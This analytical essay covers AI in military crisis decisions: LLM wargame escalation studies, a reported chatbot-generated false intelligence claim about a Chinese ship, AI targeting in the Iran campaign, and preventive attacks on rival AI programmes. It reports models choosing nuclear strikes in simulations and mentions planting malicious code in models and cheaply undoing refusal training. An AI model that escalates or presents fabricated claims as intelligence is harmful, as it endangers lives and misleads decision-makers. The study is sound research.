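Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. The scoring system may explain part of this drop. One nuclear attack adds as many points as 30 peaceful actions take away, so even a few random choices of extreme actions raise the average a lot.

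Asking the model to write down ways of reducing the conflict before it acted was more effective: the average score fell by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and there were no nuclear attacks. Telling it only to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28 per cent. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their results do show that a careful user can have a large effect, but the same flexibility may let a user who wants a hard line get one just as easily. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model could have earned a low score by giving up things its government cared about.

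### What makes a model choose war

A long game makes it hard to tell which detail of a crisis led a model to attack. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) instead asked GPT-4o mini single questions about whether to order a military intervention, which it answered on a scale from 0 to 100. He used five scenarios, some of which resembled Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022. He varied seven details of each scenario in every possible combination, which made 640 questions in total, and asked each one 100 times.

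The average answer was 35. Strong domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by about 23. Each of the harms, such as dead soldiers or damage to the economy, lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths lowered it least. A closing window of opportunity, the detail closest to the motive for preventive war, had no clear effect in most scenarios. This contrasts with Payne's games about rising powers, where the whole scenario was about the changing balance of power.

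The ranking depends partly on the values Chupilkin chose. He compared a chance of victory of at least 70 per cent with one of at most 30 per cent, a very large difference. For civilian deaths, he compared at least 10,000 with at most 5,000. If he had compared 100,000 with 100, civilian deaths might have mattered much more.

Other models also gave most weight to domestic support and, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the chance of victory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to intervene when victory was more likely. The models' overall willingness to intervene varied widely. GPT-4o's average answer was 2.1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39.1.

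Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found similar differences in how models chose targets. In 90 simulated crises, all three models tested attacked some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians in later turns than in early ones. A ministry that buys one model instead of another may therefore be accepting a different level of risk without knowing it.

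### Comparisons with people

People often escalate in wargames too, so a model's aggression is hard to judge without a human comparison. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students on American graduate courses. The four exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Some of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1, were more recent than Payne's.

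In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which only three of the exercises had, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each question had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models were hardly better than chance at predicting what the students would do.

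Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude increased the severity most, while ChatGPT changed relatively little. Yet all the models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. An official who judged such advice by its tone could easily miss how severe the recommended action was.

This comparison has little human data. The students made only 63 choices in the first round and 45 in the second. Roughly one group played each role, so there is no way to tell how often two groups of students in the same role would have agreed. Students are also a poor guide to what experienced officials would do.

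An exercise at George Mason University produced the opposite of the usual result. Jaffer and Jones report in *Artificial Instinct* that human players in a simulated conflict over Taiwan consistently tried to raise the stakes and show that they would confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The AI considered a broad range of issues in an orderly way, but Jaffer and Jones also found problems with its reliability and called for more such exercises.

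Together with League and Dawson's games, the George Mason exercise counts against the idea that language models always escalate. It does not show that the AI's choice was better, because a wargame cannot show whether firmness would deter China or provoke it.

### Testing theories of conflict

Some researchers use language models to test ideas about why states fight. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a game in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for a player was to attack while the other did nothing. Peace was second best, both attacking was third, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst. Four models played 320 games, always against copies of themselves.

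| Version of the game | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players, exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% |

The well-known solution to the ten-round game is to attack immediately. In the last round, attacking is always better because there is no future to protect. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth round either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. The models always ended up fighting, but after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds.

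Tingley's players, by contrast, fought more when the future was likely to be longer, but in that game one player was growing stronger. Neither player's strength changes in Chupilkin's game, so a longer future mainly means that both would lose more peace by fighting.

The higher share of wars with three players may be partly arithmetic. If players attacked independently and just as often as in the two-player game, adding a third would raise the share of games that end in war from 65 to about 79 per cent. There were fewer wars when players could send messages, even though the messages were free and did not bind anyone.

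The models' training data probably included a great deal about games like this, so they may be repeating textbook answers. League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Chupilkin does not claim that his results apply to real states. He recommends such games as a cheap way to explore theories and suggest hypotheses, which researchers would then have to test in other ways.

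### Advice in a real crisis

In these games the models made the decisions themselves. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions. An adviser may instead have to set out several options, explain what could go wrong and answer questions. A model that attacks when told to win a game might still give a balanced answer to an officer who asks about the risks of attacking.

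The officer who consults the model also writes the question, and these experiments suggest that the answer can change a great deal depending on whether the question mentions a deadline, sets a goal or asks for ways to reduce the conflict. If an officer believes that the enemy will soon be too strong to attack and describes the crisis that way, the model may reply with a fluent argument for acting now. His superiors could mistake this for a second opinion, although it mostly repeats what he put into the question. Someone could check for this by asking the model again without the deadline, or from the opponent's point of view.

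Before relying on a model, a ministry could also run such tests on a larger scale, putting the exact version it plans to use through many crises with different deadlines and goals. This could reveal weaknesses such as GPT-5.2's change under time pressure, but the ministry would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model. The ministry would also find it hard to judge which answers were right. For conventional crises, it could compare the model's advice with historical cases, provided the advice did not simply reflect training data on how those cases ended. It would have no such record for the most important decisions, those about nuclear war, because no two states have ever fought one.

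## What military AI in use has shown so far

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report repeated a chatbot's false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people who knew about the incident. All four said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air (Israel National News, *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*). CNN could not find out which chatbot was used or what the ship was really carrying, and neither the ship's name nor the exact date of the incident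 is public. Dozens of outlets have repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it.

The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". This neither confirms nor denies the story. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News (*3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*), cites press reports and refers only to a "potential" AI error, so it does not independently confirm the story.

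### Where someone could have caught the error

The analyst worked for a special operations command and asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of public information and secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. But most other outlets report that the chatbot itself combined the two. The difference matters because the analyst could have reread documents they had chosen, but might never have seen material the chatbot found on its own.

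In either case, the analyst could have checked the manifest to see which item the chatbot's output referred to. That might not have been enough, because some pumps, valves and special metals have both civilian and nuclear uses, and an analyst without technical training might not be able to tell which use was intended. A specialist in nuclear equipment would have been better able to judge.

Next, the analyst had AI write up the conclusion in the military's usual report format, which added no evidence but hid where the conclusion had come from. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a kind of authority laundering. Readers know to be wary of a chatbot's answer, but they assume that an analyst has done the work behind a normal report. Naming the tool in the report and citing the document behind each claim would have warned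 them.

The report then circulated through the military. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through. A long chain of readers can offer less protection than it appears to, because later readers may trust the first instead of examining the evidence. If five people examine the evidence independently and each has an even chance of spotting a mistake, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If only the first examines the evidence and the others trust him, the mistake gets through half the time.

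Commanders began preparing to board before anyone had traced the claim to its source. It can make sense to prepare and check at the same time, because a ship keeps moving and a boarding takes time to organise. But preparations also create bureaucratic momentum, which could have made the boarding harder to call off.

Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the boarding. The published accounts do not explain why they looked. If the rules require such a check before every boarding, the system worked, though very late, but if one official happened to be suspicious, as Petrov was in 1983, luck stopped the boarding. It is unclear whether written reports go through a set check like the one that exposed the false missile warning of November 1979.

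### How close it came to war

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but the sources describe only a near-boarding. For a war to follow, American troops would have had to board the ship, the boarding would probably have had to go badly, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to fail to stop the fighting. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that too little is public to say whether even a clash would have followed. If, to use invented figures, a boarding had a 10 per cent chance of causing a deadly clash, and a clash had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a war, the risk of war from boarding would have been 1 in 200. That risk is too low to justify "almost", but it is still a large one to take because of a misread cargo list.

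The United States had made a similar mistake before, without AI. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. This is only partly reassuring, because China had agreed to the search and the United States was not at war with Iran in 1993.

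### AI in the Iran campaign

The American military also used AI much more widely against Iran, mainly to find and rank targets. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, and that people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

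The United States and Israel hit about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. According to an NPR introduction copied in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, this was nearly double the scale of the opening bombardment of Iraq in 2003, and Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside Maven.

Many people were working at the same time, and they had reviewed thousands of targets before the war began, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not mean that an officer had 86 seconds to decide on each. It is also unclear how much of the speed was due to AI. Two air forces with months to prepare and plenty of missiles could have hit many targets without it, and nobody has published an estimate of how many.

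### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities said 175 died. President Trump at first blamed Iran, without offering evidence.

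Most of what is known about the cause comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. By 2017 commercial satellite images showed a wall and separate entrances, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch. At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database.

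Planners therefore started from a false record, and they had little time to correct it because the decision to open the war with a very large attack left less time to finalise targets. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to ABP Live, an Indian outlet that summarised Bloomberg's findings in Hindi. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, though officials thought one might have revealed the danger.

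AI's part in this is much less clear. Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some military staff had apparently expected Maven to flag old or contradictory data, though it is unclear why. If so, they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound, a form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure. But the public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed the old record, nor does it show that any AI system decided to attack. Palantir says that it is not responsible for gaps in the underlying intelligence and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. The company has an interest in saying so, but its first claim is consistent with the investigators' account of the database.

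Outdated records could cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because the targeting databases did not show that the embassy had moved. To show that AI made the Minab strike more likely, investigators would need to show that it left reviewers with less time for each target or made them less careful. The Pentagon's report might settle this, but in October officials said privately that they planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. About nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had still not announced any results, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian news agency's summary of a Newsweek analysis.

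### Fewer errors or faster ones

People who favour more military AI can cite Minab. Satellite pictures, the school's website and an analyst's note all contained evidence that the site was a school. No staff officer had time to search such sources for thousands of targets, but software could have compared them with the database and flagged the mismatch. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* reports that Palantir has since developed tools to re-check intelligence for inconsistencies that people have missed. If these tools work, the lesson of Minab is that the military started using AI to find targets before it used AI to check them.

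Staff shortages strengthen this argument. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the original Maven project, called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his view that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. With so few people, a command would struggle to meet that standard unless machines did some of the verifying.

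One argument against these tools is that they can raise more false alarms than a person even when they are more accurate, because they read so much more. Suppose an analyst reads 100 manifests a month and wrongly flags one of them. An AI tool reads 10,000 and wrongly flags one in a thousand. The tool is ten times as accurate but produces ten false alarms a month instead of one. It may also find a real shipment among the 9,900 manifests that nobody would otherwise have read, so it could well be worth having. But the people who check alarms now have ten times as many false ones to deal with, and without more staff, each alarm gets less attention. One source told CNN that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and some intelligence officials said it was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and share reports quickly.

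A second opinion from AI may also be less independent than it looks. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article whose author, who studies crisis decision-making, expects several American agencies to rely on the same underlying models. Their assessments could then all agree because they share a mistake, as happened before the Iraq War when American agencies relied on Curveball. An agency that checked the Chinese ship's cargo by asking a similar chatbot might have got the same wrong answer and become more confident in it.

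Nobody outside the armed forces can say which effect is larger. Finding out would require counting the errors in similar reports produced with and without AI, including errors caught early. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no numbers. The news is also a biased sample, because it covers false reports that cause aircraft to be launched but not those that software corrects.

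### Choosing targets and choosing war

Most of this evidence concerns how AI was used after a war had started. There is no public evidence that an AI system influenced Trump's order to attack Iran, though if one did, the public might not know.

The two kinds of decision also need different knowledge. A targeting system helps locate a missile launcher, and a later photograph can show whether it was right. A leader considering war has to judge what the opponent would concede, whether it would keep its promises and how it would respond to an attack. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that targeting systems are designed to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders in the Iran war confused the speed and number of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was largely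 exhausted. But Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained almost closed to tankers.

There could be an indirect connection, since a president who hears that his forces can destroy a thousand targets in a day may expect a short, easy war and demand more in negotiations. Historians would need the briefings from before 28 February to know whether this happened in 2026.

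The Chinese ship incident is more relevant to how wars start, because a mistaken analysis could have brought the United States into conflict with a country it was not fighting. But it is only one incident, and the mistake was about cargo, so it provides no evidence on whether AI makes leaders better or worse at judging an opponent's resolve.

### The Pentagon's rules

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy, promising to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. According to a memo quoted by the Hindustan Times, the aim was to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel leading AI models "at all classification levels". The department later said that more than 1.3 million of them had used its GenAI.mil platform within five months. It is not known whether the analyst in the ship incident was using it.

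The rules for checking what these tools produce have not kept up with their use. CNN's sources said different parts of the government use different tools under different orders, with no common standard for verifying the results. One said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

The Pentagon's best-known rule in this area is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and it sets out how the department must test and approve such weapons. Those testing and approval requirements mostly don't cover decision-support systems, such as a chatbot that interprets a manifest or a program that helps planners compile a list of targets for people to approve, because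 these systems are not weapons.

In both the ship incident and the Minab strike, people made every decision to use force or prepare to use it, so a rule that only required a human decision would have prevented neither. A more useful rule would specify what the person must examine before deciding. It could require reports to disclose when AI contributed to their conclusions, and require someone who had not used the tool to check the original evidence before any use of force. This would take time, and commanders would need an exception for attacks already under way, but that exception would not cover a case like the slow cargo ship.

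The three senators also want tighter standards. They criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security, and accused it of treating safeguards as obstacles to speed.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States announced on 25 September, a week after CNN's report, that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. The announcement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the two countries had also agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, which Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. None of this shows that the channel is working yet, or that the two armed forces would use it in a crisis.

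If it does work, it could have helped with the Chinese ship in two ways. Before the boarding, American officials could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying. China would have denied that it was carrying nuclear components whether or not it was, so the denial alone would have proved little, but China could have offered an inspection in a neutral port, as it did with the *Yinhe*. After a boarding, the United States could have explained quickly that it had acted on a false report. Chinese leaders would have had reason to doubt this too, because a government that had boarded the ship to intimidate them could also blame a chatbot. To be believed, the Americans might have had to hand over the report and show how the analyst produced it, revealing some of the secret intelligence behind it.

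## How advanced AI might change bargaining and the motive for preventive war

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to keep the rival from getting ahead. Predictions about such attacks, and about how AI will affect bargaining in a crisis, rest on theory and guesses about what future systems will be able to do. Many predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

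### Hidden software and visible forces

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images and estimate a data centre's computing power, but they cannot see what software it runs. A developer may also keep its best model to itself for months. Even the developer may not know exactly what a model can do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has more computing power to reason for longer.

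A state whose strength lies in such software cannot easily prove it. Demonstrating a cyberattack lets the victim fix the weakness it exploited, but describing one is unconvincing because a weak state could make the same claim.

But AI could make other forces easier to assess. Software that compares satellite images, radio signals and shipping records might show that a brigade has no fuel or that a navy has few working ships. This effect should outweigh secrecy when a war would depend on ships, ammunition and trained troops, because states can't build up or move these entirely in secret. Secrecy should matter more if the war would depend on software, or if armies can fool the analysis with decoys. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military use AI for purposes that include deception, so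 AI may also help armies hide their forces.

Neither effect reveals much about resolve. Fearon argues that even a superintelligent machine could not reliably predict whether the United States and China would fight in 2028, because the answer depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

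Better intelligence can also increase the risk of war when a state would otherwise have been cautious. In the earlier bargaining example, A made the risky demand only if it thought B was more than 43 per cent likely to be reluctant. Suppose AI now gives A a report on B's resolve that is right nine times in ten. If A had put that likelihood at 50 per cent, the report would cut the risk of war from 50 to 5 per cent. But if A had put it at 40 per cent, it would have made the cautious demand without the report. With the report, A makes the risky demand whenever B is reported to be reluctant, and because the report is sometimes wrong, the risk of war rises from zero to 6 per cent.

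Finding a rival's forces also makes them easier to destroy. A state that can track its rival's missile trucks is less likely to misjudge the rival's strength, but it has more to gain from striking first, and the rival knows this.

Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which governments guess at each other's progress, and that faster and more open development could shorten it. Brundage, in the same collection, in effect argues that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but racing governments have good reason to keep secrets.

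### Threats that machines carry out

In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) think autonomous weapons could make threats more credible without a large mobilisation, because they project force cheaply and precisely. A state that expects to lose machines instead of soldiers may actually be more willing to fight. But a reluctant government can send a few hundred drones to a border almost as easily as a resolute one, so doing this reveals less about resolve than calling up reservists does. Lower expected losses from fighting also narrow the range of settlements that both states prefer to war.

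A government could go further and let software decide when to retaliate. Experienced players in the CSIS crisis games already worried about how an opponent's AI would interpret their moves, and an automatic response would worry them more. A rival would find the threat hard to believe, because the government could change the code after showing it. Showing the code would also reveal how to avoid triggering retaliation. The government might therefore accept all the danger of an automatic response and get little deterrence from it.

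A government that delegates retaliation to a machine loses the chance to hold back. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose not to bomb the site that had shot down an American plane, but a machine told to bomb any such site would have done so. If both sides had such machines, a single accident could start an exchange of attacks that neither leader wanted. Mishra and colleagues warn more generally that heavy use of AI in decisions could cause unintended clashes and leave less room for diplomacy. The risk is smaller if the machine only shoots down incoming missiles, because a false alarm would then usually just waste an interceptor, though the interceptor could hit an airliner.

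### When a state might attack a rival's AI programme

Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders expected Japan to be much weaker within a few years. A government could come to fear that a rival's AI programme will weaken its position in the same way. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when a government would attack. Its four variables, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

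The expected shift in power matters most when it is large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up by doing its own research or copying its rival's. A small lead could become too large to close if AI systems can quickly design better successors.

An attack can destroy a rival's computer chips and power supplies, but the rival keeps its trained engineers and may have copies of its software elsewhere. The attacker also risks retaliation, which could be nuclear. "Conflict" here includes cases where a stronger rival later makes extreme demands without fighting.

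Some invented figures show how the four variables interact. A government thinks a rival's programme has a 30 per cent chance of leading to lasting dominance, a loss it rates at 100. It believes an attack would certainly stop the programme, but would bring a direct loss of 5 and a 10 per cent chance of a general war, which it also rates at 100. Attacking would therefore avoid an expected loss of 30 but bring an expected loss of 15. Each of the other rows changes one belief.

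| What the government believes | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 30 | 15 |
| It could catch up in a few years, so the loss is only 20 | 6 | 15 |
| The attack has a one-in-three chance of stopping the programme | 10 | 15 |
| The attack has a 40 per cent chance of causing a general war | 30 | 45 |
| A general war is just as likely if it does not attack | 30 | 5 |

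The last belief is especially dangerous because a government that held it would attack even with a one-in-three chance of success. The attack would prevent an expected loss of 10 and cause a loss of 5. In all these cases both sides might still prefer a deal, so the attack also depends on the rising state being unable to commit to sharing power later, as in the two-period model.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion after analysing three scenarios. A likely reason is that a state with a monopoly already knows the technology works and may have better weapons because of it, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast. The closest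 precedent is reassuring, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly.

Data centres can become targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a government would start a war over a data centre.

### What leaders believe about AI

Karl Mueller argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, which may be wrong. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack a rival that it feared was about to gain that ability. False beliefs about the power of the offensive may have had a similar effect before 1914.

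Some experimental evidence supports this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first advocated a more aggressive American response. They also wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures, which would have left less chance for someone to question that belief. But people who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

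Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Maven project, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that such uncertainty could strengthen the pressure to attack, or could discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a vague danger.

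Governments may also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A company's product announcement could therefore alarm a foreign government even if the US military had no plans to use the product.

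Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI is extremely powerful may make them more likely to attack. The dilemma is less serious if AI's military advantages are modest, because accurate advice should then calm leaders.

### Would AI give one state lasting dominance?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks the danger is serious. He estimates a 70 per cent or so chance that China, if the United States is ahead in AI, will expect to lose its independence or its place as a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will use sabotage or force that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war.

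Multiplying these gives his overall estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage works. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks in some form, and about a 17 per cent chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. Not every such case would become a war, since the United States might move its computers underground and carry on.

Delaney's figures look far higher than Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, partly because the attacks he considers start with hacking and covert damage to cables, and only later reach assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. A great deal of sabotage could happen without a war. The percentages are still one researcher's judgement, and there are no past cases to check them against.

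The argument that AI could give one state lasting dominance depends largely on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. A state that can destroy its enemy's cities after suffering a first strike is very hard to conquer, even if its army is weak. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. Before its rivals could respond, the leading state could then build enough sensors and missiles to make a disarming first strike realistic.

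Pruet and colleagues give the example of submarines, which are useful for retaliation because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made as much progress as in a century at the old rate. They present this as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

Fearon doubts that such a strike would ever look safe. If a state has 100 hidden launchers and its enemy has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the enemy will destroy all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate. The attacker could not test the whole operation in advance, so it could not be confident in these percentages.

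The defender can protect its nuclear forces by adding decoys, moving launchers at random, or keeping submarines in deep lakes that enemy navies can't reach. Fearon even suggests that it could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country. That might restore deterrence, but if the enemy found a bomb during a crisis, the discovery could start a war. He accepts that an arms race to protect nuclear forces would itself be dangerous.

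Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, thinks people also exaggerate the advantages advanced AI would bring on the ordinary battlefield. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a brilliant gamble that could have ended with the German army cut off. An AI might find the best gamble available and still lose. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Better weapons also do not solve the problem of governing a conquered country, as the United States found in Afghanistan.

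Weisiger's examples come from wars in which both sides could adapt at roughly similar speeds, so they are weaker evidence about the danger FAI describes, a state that can develop and build weapons ten times more cheaply than its rivals. But Fearon's argument applies there too, as long as hiding a few warheads stays easier than finding all of them. He and Weisiger therefore make a strong case that lasting dominance over a nuclear power is unlikely, though states without nuclear weapons have more to fear.

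### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using states' fear of a rival's dominance to keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to get sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking its training runs or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published by AI Frontiers, argues that states already have strong reasons to threaten such sabotage, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence.

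The threat works only if each state can see what the other is building, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory of secret arming. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A spy who sees a large training run still has to guess what the finished model will be able to do.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Delaney answers that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. A saboteur could also plant malicious code in a model, or just claim to have done so, and make its owner afraid to trust it with military work.

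There is also no clear point at which to attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a state can enlarge its AI systems gradually without ever taking an obviously threatening step. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter, and that a state could clarify them by starting with minor sabotage. This is reasonable if the victim understands the message, but Jervis's examples of misread warnings suggest that it may not, and an attack on a data centre might look like the start of a larger war. Brundage would allow threats of force only against states that had broken agreed safety standards, which would at least define the offence in advance.

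The proposal also conflicts with the most direct way to discourage attacks. According to Clark, the RAND framework recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that an attack would achieve little. Mutual sabotage needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Delaney draws the odd conclusion that a supporter of the scheme should build them in remote places and not make their cybersecurity too good. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, prefer resilience and would prepare the United States to survive whatever its rivals develop. But hardening takes time, and a rival that fears the finished programme may attack before the hardening is complete, as Israel said it had to do when Iran was building bunkers.

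### Verifying limits on AI

If hidden progress is the problem, the obvious remedy is a limit on AI that both sides can verify. Patell and Guest divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the systems they know about either lack some dangerous ability or will refuse to use it. They would also have to confirm that no other powerful systems exist, which could mean tracking computer chips across a whole country. The inspectors in Iraq faced the same difficulty of proving that nothing was hidden.

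Even a known model is hard to check. Developers can train it to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can cheaply undo this training. Inspectors would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the model since they tested it. Special chips might eventually enforce limits automatically, but their designers expect them to take several years to develop.

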